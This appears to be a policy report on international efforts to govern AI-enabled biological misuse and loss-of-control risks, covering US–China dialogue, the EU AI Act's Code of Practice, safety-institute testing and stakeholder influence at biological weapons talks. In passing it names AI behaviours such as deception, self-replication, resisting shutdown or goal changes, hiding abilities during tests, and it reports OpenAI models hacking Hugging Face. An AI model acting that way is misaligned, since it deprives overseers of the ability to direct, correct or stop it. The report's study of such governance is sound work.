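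Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul named help with biological weapons and autonomous replication without human approval as severe risks. The resemblance does not prove that the meeting influenced them, because the same ideas were circulating in company policies and British government papers. Ideas reach official talks more reliably through people. Bengio, for example, can bring wording he has already tested on Chinese colleagues to governments through the International AI Safety Report or the UN's scientific panel.

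Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In a July podcast (Brookings, 2026), David Edelman, a participant in the dialogue, described the setting as one of mutual interest without mutual trust. He added that the political relationship proceeds separately from anything academics discuss. Track 2 participants can prepare a definition of an incident, for instance, but they cannot ensure that Bessent's successor keeps the channel open.

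### Does an agreement lack its preconditions?

Lewis argued on 31 August, less than four weeks before the Washington summit, that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are out of touch with reality. In Lewis's view, the United States has lost the habit of negotiating formal agreements with its opponents, and hardly anyone wants one now. Lewis then set out what an agreement would require.

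**A shared perception of danger.** According to Lewis, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and leaders' memories of the Second World War made Washington and Moscow fear another global war, which gave them a common reason to negotiate. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, although the summer's incidents affected companies in both the United States and China. GCSP says that almost no government disputes the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons, and a speaker at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, argued that neither country gains if small groups can acquire such weapons. These are experts' views, and the presidents' texts refer only to "risks".

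History partly supports Lewis. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. But no biological catastrophe preceded the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 largely because it saw little military use for them. Governments can therefore agree because the stakes are low as well as because they are afraid, though Soviet cheating on the convention shows that such an agreement may achieve little without verification.

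**Agreement that the risk needs action.** Lewis wrote that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and that China appeared to believe it could manage them without pausing development. The September summit weakened the claim that China was unwilling to talk, since China accepted both a dialogue and a channel. Chinese officials have since asked for more rules than Washington will consider. Lewis's point about pausing is better supported. Trump has rejected calls to slow frontier development, and nothing in either text would delay a model. Russia remains outside the process.

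Lewis argues that the number of participants should be small, that the UN is the wrong place to begin, and that company leaders should not sit as equals with states. A format limited to the United States and China would be simplest, but Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to join. The new channel meets this condition because it has only two members, which suits loss-of-control risks better than biological ones.

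An agreement needs the support of the leaders of the major nuclear powers, and one without China would have limited value. The American and Chinese presidents agreed to the channel themselves, so this condition is met for now. But their support is fragile and could weaken, as it did for the Geneva talks when the American administration changed.

Lewis suspects that China might negotiate in order to slow American progress, and recalls that in conventional arms talks China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. The suspicion is mutual. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. A limit on training or release would invite this tactic far more than an incident alert would, because an alert slows nobody down.

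**Practical controls**

Restrictions on biological equipment can easily be too broad, because the equipment also has peaceful uses. Lewis adds that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but no easier to use. That argument is strongest for states, which must fear retaliation.

Lewis's conditions are a persuasive test for a treaty that limits AI development, and the governments would still fail it. But the conditions are too demanding for narrower steps. GCSP argues that states almost never start with a comprehensive regime for a new technology and instead begin with practical measures to reduce risk. Its civil aviation example is doubtful, since governments negotiated a broad convention in 1944, but the US–Soviet hotline fits well. The two governments opened it in 1963, when they agreed on very little else, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals nine years later.

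The German Marshall Fund reaches a similar conclusion about the Washington summit, which it expected to achieve little but to lay the groundwork for later coordination. The risk is that leaders treat that groundwork as enough. A channel can reduce the chance of a war over an accident, but it would not keep a dangerous biological model off the internet or make a developer test whether it can still switch off its agents.

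## Which rules and tests reach the companies that build advanced AI?

The European Union's AI Act is the only law above the national level that requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply and names both biological misuse and loss of control as risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules, and it can order a model off the European market. Other international efforts aimed at developers are weaker, and most only give advice.

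| Instrument | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Legal force | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Named in the Code | Named and defined in the Code | The Act binds companies; the Code is voluntary | The European Parliament and a weighted majority of governments pass the law; the Commission enforces it |
| Council of Europe AI convention | None | None | Not yet in force | Each signatory decides whether to ratify |
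| Network of safety institutes | None in its agreed principles | None in its agreed principles | None | Members publish what they agree on |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | None | Voluntary, unless a law or contract demands it | National standards bodies vote |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Research priorities | Research priorities | None | Writers revise a draft until researchers broadly agree |

### Which models the AI Act covers

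The EU AI Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

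The independent experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add criteria based on what a model can do.

A threshold based on computing power suits loss-of-control risks better than biological ones. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose mainly if it can generate language, images or video. A biological design tool trained only on genomes would therefore usually fall outside these rules, even if it could design a dangerous virus. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would have an advisory group monitor such tools, but its binding duties apply to DNA suppliers.

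### How the Code treats the two risks

The Code places biological risk in a wider category, "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". Including accidents makes this category broader than the one in the G7's code for developers, which covers only weapons. Loss of control means people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and AI systems that build or improve other AI systems on their own.

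A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to follow these steps for each model:

1. It identifies the risks. Biological misuse and loss of control are on a list of four that every signatory has to consider, along with cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The company writes scenarios of how each could cause harm.
2. It tests the model's abilities and tendencies, for example with uplift studies, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
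3. It sets acceptance criteria. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's ability or a safeguard fails.
4. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it restricts or withholds the model, adds safeguards and starts again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the company must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.
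5. It sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market.

The third step has the same weakness as the companies' promises at the Seoul summit, because each company chooses its own levels. Nobody had to check those levels under the Seoul promises, but under the Code the AI Office receives the company's full safety framework, its reasons for accepting each risk, the test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test, and it can ask for more.

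Measurable levels are also harder to set for loss of control. A tester can count how many steps of a laboratory procedure a model explains correctly, but whether the model would resist shutdown depends on its tendencies as well as its abilities, and a model that recognises a test may hide them. The Code partly allows for this by asking companies to tell the AI Office about changes that affect their safeguards, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. The UK AI Security Institute's findings on monitoring suggest that companies may have to report such changes often.

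Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and any written reasoning the models produce. The evaluators can test a version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what an attacker might be able to do with the model after removing the others. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and usually cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

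### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Earlier proposals for international incident reporting centred on a deadline of about 72 hours. The Code instead sets four deadlines, which run from when a company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in an incident.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
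| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines work better for loss of control than for biological misuse. A company can often see from its own logs that an agent has broken into another computer. After an outbreak, investigators might need months to find out that the attacker had used a particular model, and the ten-day period would start only then.

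There is also no fixed deadline for responding to a near miss. If a company discovered that users could easily bypass its biological safeguards but knew of no harm, it would have to reassess the model and update its report "within a reasonable amount of time". The Commission could fill this gap without a change to the Act by revising the Code to set a short deadline for failures of biological safeguards.

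The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires companies to assign internal responsibility for four tasks: overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring how others manage it, and checking that the whole system works. One way to comply is to give the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. That person would have less reason to approve a risky release to meet a launch date.

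### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant to biological misuse and loss of control. Many of the 21, such as IBM and the writing-software firm WRITER, do not build frontier models, so the safety chapter affects fewer than 21 companies.

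Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code creates legal uncertainty and includes "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed, and none was on the Commission's list a year later.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. If Meta or any Chinese developer offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must assess and reduce that risk and find another way to show that it has done so. Signing the Code makes compliance easier to show. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI set out its compliance two days before enforcement began.

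### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for the first year. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

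The AI Office does not license models, so a company can release one without its approval. The European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and has formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could be especially useful for loss-of-control risks, since employees may be the only people who see a model misbehave before release.

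Incidents that summer soon tested the EU's new powers. The Chinese business outlet Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, an EU politician who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

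Questions are a mild form of enforcement, and the AI Office may have too few staff to do much more. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its safety team. The Commission has asked for another 38 in the 2027 budget. The experts who led work on the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety team alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

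Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risk management, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biology and loss of control just because neither had produced a visible "warning shot". The Hugging Face hack was arguably a warning shot for loss of control, but biology has had no comparable incident, so officials who set priorities by recent events would probably give it less attention.

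A later law, the AI Omnibus, changed other parts of the Act. According to Yicai, it postponed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. A Lawfare article written during the Omnibus negotiations found that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

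### Where European law stops

The Act applies to any company that sells its models in the EU, including American and Chinese developers. These developers may then follow the same rules everywhere, because running two systems would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

The effect should be strongest for measures that a company can take only once. If a company filters dangerous pathogen information out of a model's training data to satisfy the AI Office, users in Brazil and Kenya get the filtered model too. The effect is weaker for measures that a company can switch on by region. A developer could screen biological questions more strictly in Europe than elsewhere, and a would-be attacker could avoid the stricter screening by connecting from another country.

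A company can also stay out of the European market or delay releasing a model there. If a company publishes a model's weights, the Commission can order it to withdraw the model but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The Act's most serious limit for loss of control is that it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A company could argue that its model was still in an internal test. The Commission could reply that a test becomes a real-world one when it reaches another company's servers, and that the Code's signatories agreed to manage risks during development as well.

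If the companies' argument prevailed, the Act would not cover some of the most dangerous situations, because developers use their best models internally, including to help build the next ones, before releasing them. A law based on market access covers biological misuse more reliably than it covers risks from internal use, since a biological attacker without inside access usually has to wait for a release.

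The Act also exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover state weapons programmes. Political pressure could weaken enforcement too. Soares reports that President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. The Commission keeps its powers, but such threats make it riskier to use them against an American company.

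### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must identify and reduce risks to all three throughout an AI system's life, and give people a way to complain. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium. A government could cite this duty to support a ban on dangerous biological uses, though the convention does not require one.

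The rules of the Council of Europe's AI convention apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so ratification gives European developers few new duties.

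The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exemptions resemble those in the AI Act and leave a similar gap for a model that escapes during development.

By June 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel, but not China (Council of Europe, 2026). By October only the EU had ratified it, after the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, 2026). Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of three months or slightly longer. Four more parties must therefore ratify, and at least three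 of them must be member states because the EU is not one. Even if all four did so before the end of December, the convention could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

Once in force, the treaty will be more durable than a summit declaration, and its parties will meet regularly to discuss how it works. But advocates concerned with biological misuse and loss of control would gain little by pressing governments to ratify it. They could instead focus on the EU's Code, which already lists both risks and is backed by a regulator.

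### The network of safety institutes

A regulator can enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities only if testers can measure them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, works on this measurement. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

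The members have run three joint exercises. In the first, in late 2024, testers compared their results on the same Meta model for general knowledge, multilingual ability and invented answers. In 2025 they tested safeguards in ten languages, then examined whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. None of the exercises covered biological misuse, and only the one on agents tested anything close to loss of control. The American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude for biological abilities before its release in 2024, but outside the network's exercises.

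In February 2026 the network published the principles its members had agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

- decide what they want to find out before they start
- report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test
- choose between measuring a model's best possible performance and its performance in normal use
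- check the records of a test for mistakes
- describe each evaluation separately, with headline findings that non-specialists can understand
- state how uncertain the results are
- consider other languages and cultures

For biological risks, it matters whether a test measures a model's best or normal performance, because a determined attacker could spend a week finding the prompts and tools that get the most out of the model.

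The network's members had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a capability leads to harm, what to test first when money is short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole system rather than the model alone. The last question matters for loss of control because an agent's power depends on its passwords, tools and permissions as well as its model.

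Three members have since offered answers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Singapore's institute recommends testing whole systems in realistic environments, and France's suggests starting with tests that need few resources and investigating further where they find a warning sign. Canada's favours openness, except for details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions on biological weapons. At a meeting in Seoul in July, the network also completed its first guidance document for outside evaluators. Its next guidance will focus on agents.

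### A retreat from safety?

The network's new name dropped the word "safety", and the timing supports the view that governments were retreating from it. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI's work in the network aims for practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The February principles do not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The network hasn't agreed whether tests should start from possible harms, so it could spend years refining benchmarks that have little to do with either risk.

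Members describe the change as a focus on measurement. This addresses a real problem, since evaluators in different countries get conflicting results from the same model, and a limit does little if companies can pass by choosing convenient test settings. The narrower purpose may also have helped keep the United States as a member. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, but it hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed the new name and still takes part.

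Both views are partly right. The network has produced more practical guidance since the change than before, but it has not defined what counts as a dangerous result. It could answer its critics by running a joint exercise to test whether operators can stop an AI agent that has a reason to continue. This would fit the network's planned work on agents and would also count as measurement.

### How principles become technical standards

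A standard turns a general aim into something an auditor can check. For example, if the aim is that people should be able to stop an AI agent, a standards committee would have to decide which agents this covers, whether stopping one includes stopping any copies or helper agents it has started, how many seconds the operator has, and how many trials the agent must pass. It would also have to specify difficult test conditions, such as stopping an agent that is close to finishing its task. The standards that Britain's AI Security Institute has promised before the G20 summit in Miami could begin to supply these details.

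Experts from national standards bodies draft standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and their countries then vote on them. A draft normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. China and the United States both take part in ISO's work on AI, and neither has a veto. This makes ISO one of the few places where the two countries could agree on a test of whether AI agents can be stopped without negotiating a treaty, though each could still ignore it.

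Many current AI standards cover how organisations manage AI rather than how AI systems perform. To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation needs a process for handling AI risks, but the standard sets no limit on what a model may do. A certified company could therefore still release a model that helps people make pathogens.

In the EU, standards can have legal consequences. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a harmonised standard. If the Commission accepts it, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers. The AI Act allows developers of models with systemic risk to rely on the Code only until such a standard exists. A technical committee's text could therefore eventually replace the Code's wording on biological misuse and loss of control. Delays are likely, since late standards were one reason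 for postponing the high-risk rules.

### What researchers still need to find out

Gaps in the science often limit standards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the research that is needed, drawing on a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and several safety institutes. They took part as individuals, so the text does not bind their employers. The process did, however, include Chinese researchers, whom the network leaves out.

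On loss of control, its priorities include:

- tests that still work when a model realises it is being tested and hides its abilities or aims
- ways to measure whether a model can undermine human control and tends to do so, with red lines clear enough to apply
- checks on the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI systems
- methods to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable
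- safeguards built from AI systems that do not act on their own
- measures of how far AI has automated AI research, and secure ways to tell authorities about powerful models that companies use only internally

The last item would address the main gap in the AI Act, because a regulator cannot act on a model it does not know about. The second item would help with the Code's acceptance criteria, which are supposed to set measurable levels, although researchers have not yet agreed how to measure a tendency to resist control.

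A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including giving an agent as few permissions as possible and ensuring that people can interrupt it. Usable tools already exist for some of these principles, but methods for groups of interacting agents are still immature. Standards bodies could address permissions and interruption now and wait for further research before covering multi-agent systems.

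The Singapore Consensus finds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, so more research alone would not be enough.

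## Who shapes the outcomes, and how can their influence be measured?

In forums that decide by consensus, a state's influence is obvious when it blocks a text. Other influence is harder to see. Chairs set the agenda, middle powers often draft the compromise, companies hold evidence that regulators need, and donors pay for some experts to attend. Researchers can trace this influence through drafts, transcripts and interviews, but these sources are much more reliable evidence of who said what than of who changed the result.

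### Three tools for mapping stakeholders

A stakeholder is any state, official, company, expert or group that affects a forum's result or is affected by it. Advocates often sort stakeholders on a power–interest grid, by how much power each has over a decision and how much it cares about that decision. They work closely with a powerful and interested government, avoid annoying a powerful but indifferent one, and keep interested groups with little power informed. They check on the rest only occasionally.

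*Environmental Scanning* (Mendelow, 1981), the conference paper that textbooks usually credit for the power-interest grid, related a stakeholder's power to how quickly an organisation's surroundings change. Later writers replaced the second measure with interest. The grid does not record which side a stakeholder is on, so a supporter and an opponent with similar power and interest share a square. It also needs redrawing for each forum, because a stakeholder's power varies between them. Russia can block a text under the Biological Weapons Convention, but it was not represented at the Bletchley Park summit.

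In 1997 Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed that a stakeholder's salience, meaning how much attention a firm's managers give it, depends on three attributes: power, legitimacy (whether others accept its claim as proper) and urgency (whether its claim is important and cannot wait). Stakeholders with all three get attention first. Those with legitimacy and urgency but no power depend on others to take up their cause. Most people at risk from an engineered pandemic are in this position.

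Uganda's delegate appealed to legitimacy and urgency at the biological weapons talks in August 2026. The United Nations transcript of the closing meeting records him pointing to his country's many outbreaks and objecting that experts might discuss them with nobody from the region present. The salience model helps explain why such an appeal has influence. But it assumes a manager who decides whose claims matter, while at a treaty meeting up to 189 governments may each rank the claims differently.

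The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the third tool in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A proposal can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, so having more veto players, or ones who disagree more, tends to reduce the number of proposals that can pass. Whoever writes the proposal can choose their favorite among these.

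This tool suits consensus forums well, but its simple form leaves out the consequences of refusing. Togo has the same formal right to block a text as the United States, but a small state that used it alone might lose aid or goodwill. The tool is also of little use for measuring the influence of actors with no vote, such as companies and scientists, who may change what governments want before the meeting starts.

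### What each group can use

States that can block a decision exert influence mainly by refusing to agree. On 17 August 2026, the United States and Russia each blocked the other's preferred text. The United States wanted to remove words about creating a legally binding verification mechanism, while Russia would accept only a legally binding one. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia then withheld its agreement to a separate sentence on who would lead the planned scientific body, citing "the same logic" as the American refusal.

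Middle powers more often exert influence by drafting text. Peru led a small group on confidence-building measures, the reports that member states are supposed to file each year. Some delegations wanted to change the forms, while others wanted to add voluntary transparency exercises. On the last afternoon of the August session, Peru presented a compromise paragraph. Australia asked for time because it had not seen the text, but later said it had no objection, and the plenary accepted the paragraph. CBW Events reports that delegations had then provisionally agreed on the whole section.

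Chairs influence both the draft and the agenda. In February Ambassador Meyer introduced paragraphs that delegates had not discussed before and chose the diplomats who would lead small groups. CBW Events reports that one of them, Bastiaan Blaauw of the Netherlands, consulted delegations about a disputed paragraph on verification and concluded that Meyer's original was still the best basis for work. A chair's draft is hard to replace when its critics disagree with each other. Secretariats have less influence, but the convention's small staff circulate each new version and calculate the percentages by which delegates judge their progress.

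AI companies can agree on practices before governments do. Their main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum cannot regulate anyone, but in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. The companies decided what to share and with whom, and no government had a vote. A single company can also exert influence by refusing to join an agreement. When Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, it reduced the number of developers that had promised to follow the code, though it did not change the wording.

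Scientists usually gain influence through their expertise. The British prime minister's proposal for a Manchester Compact drew on a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, whose staff test unreleased models. Attention to scientists' work has less effect on its own. Meyer cited recent reports of AI-designed viruses when he opened the August session, 11 days after Brian Hie's team had published its study, but CBW Events' daily reports mention no change to the draft as a result.

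Civil society groups sometimes write the text that governments later negotiate over, as three institutions did with the Tianjin guidelines. Others get access without much visible effect. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, ran the official consultation for the 2025 Paris summit. It gathered views from 10,000 citizens and more than 200 experts, and summarized their message as a call for "constructive vigilance". The summit's declaration still left out both biological and loss-of-control risks.

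Funders can decide who attends. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the European Union's members helped pay for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session. Funders can also threaten to withhold money. The Netherlands did this with its contribution to the planned cooperation fund, calling a fund closed to the EU "defunct from the start". The matter was still unsettled at the end of the week.

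### Four kinds of evidence

In a 2008 article on lobbying in the EU, the political scientist Andreas Dür compared three ways to measure influence: tracing how a decision came about, asking people who they thought had influence, and checking the result against what each side wanted. Each has weaknesses, so Dür recommended combining them. Researchers studying the forums that deal with AI and biology have four main kinds of evidence to combine.

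A researcher can trace influence by comparing successive drafts, marking every change, and searching earlier statements and papers for the same words. A match suggests influence only if the drafters had probably seen the earlier document, and even then both texts may have borrowed from a third.

**Attendance and speaking records** show who had an opportunity to influence the text, but they can mislead. Meyer told delegates in August that he would treat silence as agreement and that supporters of a paragraph did not need to speak, so counting speeches would overstate the importance of objectors. The records also omit closed meetings. Up to five small groups met at the same time that week, some delegations had only one person available, and Australia and Spain said they could not attend every group.

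Automatic transcripts also introduce errors. In the UN's transcript for 17 August, "Tianjin" appears as "changing" in the United Arab Emirates' statement and as "DDT anti" in Pakistan's, so a keyword search would miss both. CBW Events describes Russia as "tangentially" opposed to the American position, but the transcript has "diametrically", which fits what Russia asked for.

**Lobbying registers.** The EU's register lists organisations' lobbying budgets and the laws they try to influence. American lobbyists file quarterly reports on their spending, the issues they lobbied on and the parts of government they contacted. Neither source shows exactly what a lobbyist asked for. The UN has no equivalent, so there may be no public record of a company's talks with diplomats in Geneva.

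Researchers can interview people on several sides about who changed a particular passage, without telling them what the others answered. Advocates have reasons to exaggerate their role, and diplomats may prefer to hide a concession. For example, The Future Society reports that a UN General Assembly resolution on AI reflected its feedback. To test this, a researcher would check whether the wording was absent from the draft before the group commented, whether anyone else had asked for it, and whether the drafters remember why they added it.

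Neither attending a meeting nor getting the desired result proves that an actor had influence. In 1980, the philosopher Brian Barry distinguished power from luck. A lucky actor gets what it wants because others happen to want the same thing. Conversely, a delegation may dislike the final text but still have prevented a much worse one. Researchers have to estimate what the text would have been without that actor, and the records are rarely enough to settle this.

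### Tracing one sentence: the Tianjin guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are principles that institutions can use to write codes of conduct for scientists. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, produced them in 2021. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) presented them to the convention's member states that April. They are voluntary, so the dispute is about how much recognition governments should give them.

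The United States supported endorsing the guidelines at the 2022 Review Conference. The BWC Working Group chair's draft of October 2025 was milder and would have had member states "welcome" them as "one of the useful models for voluntary use", but the American delegation refused to agree to this that December. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that the delegation objected to a paragraph that endorsed these guidelines and mentioned no others, and gives the reversal as an example of how domestic political change affects positions in Geneva.

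By August 2026, the paragraph had two sentences. The first encouraged voluntary use of guidelines and codes of conduct in general. The second would have member states "acknowledge the development of" the Tianjin guidelines. On 17 August, ten delegations commented.

| Delegation | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| United States | Delete the Tianjin sentence and keep the general one |
| Russia | Delete the general sentence, keep the Tianjin one and add "as a model for voluntary use" |
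| China | Keep "acknowledge" |
| Pakistan | Keep "acknowledge" |
| Iran | Change "acknowledge" to "take note"; Cuba's version was also acceptable |
| Cuba | Name the guidelines in the general sentence as one example, with no verb of recognition |
| India | Accept Russia's addition, but avoid implying that the guidelines came from the convention |
| United Arab Emirates | Make clear that the guidelines are not binding and have no special status |
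| Peru | Keep the original, or call the guidelines "a useful reference" |
| Canada | Keep the original |

China told the meeting that it had already accepted "acknowledge" instead of "endorse" because of concerns from "some countries", and could not weaken the wording further. It asked the one country that still objected to explain why. The transcript records no answer from the United States. The plenary left the sentence unsettled, and Meyer planned to look for other wording with some delegations.

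Nine delegations could accept some mention of the guidelines, but one could prevent agreement without giving a reason. In December the United States complained that the text singled out one set of guidelines. The August version at least partly addressed this by mentioning other codes first, but the United States still wanted the sentence deleted, so the December complaint was probably not its only reason. Russia's proposed addition closely followed words from the October draft, so it was less new than it looked.

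Tsebelis's approach helps explain why negotiations over the sentence stalled. Suppose the options run from 0 (no mention) through 1 ("take note"), 2 ("acknowledge") and 3 ("welcome") to 4 ("endorse"). In UN usage, "take note" implies neither approval nor disapproval. If delegates fail to agree, the result is 0, so no change of verb can win over a government that most wants 0. If the United States actually most wants 1, Iran's proposal could solve the problem.

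On the same scale, China should prefer "take note" to nothing. China may have been bluffing when it said it could go no lower, or it may have been counting on being able to delay other paragraphs in return. Looking at one sentence alone would miss that kind of trade.

How much China lost also depends on the starting point. The final wording was two steps weaker than "endorse" but only one step weaker than "welcome", the term in the October draft. The records do not identify the "some countries" that persuaded China to move, so attributing the whole change to Washington would be a guess. India and the United Arab Emirates, for instance, also wanted to limit the guidelines' status.

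The transcript also doesn't reveal the American motive. The United States may have objected to China's sponsorship or to the guidelines themselves, or it may have wanted something to trade in December. Interviews might narrow this down. The trace also measures influence over wording, which may have little to do with conduct. For example, a university that already uses the guidelines is unlikely to drop them because diplomats chose a weaker verb.

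### When a state is not one actor

"The United States" is too broad a label for a stakeholder map, because an American university centre helped write guidelines that the American government now wants to leave out of the report. The government has also changed position. In August Meyer told the American delegation that it had changed its mind about outside donors to the cooperation fund. A map from the previous year would have been wrong about the delegation's position on both the guidelines and the donors.

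Parts of a government can also disagree at the same moment. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department and the White House science office were competing for control of AI policy during September's G20 meeting in North Carolina. Michael Kratsios of the science office ran the first day's programme, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was to lead the second. Kratsios also discussed data centres with Elon Musk, although officials had reportedly planned to avoid the subject.

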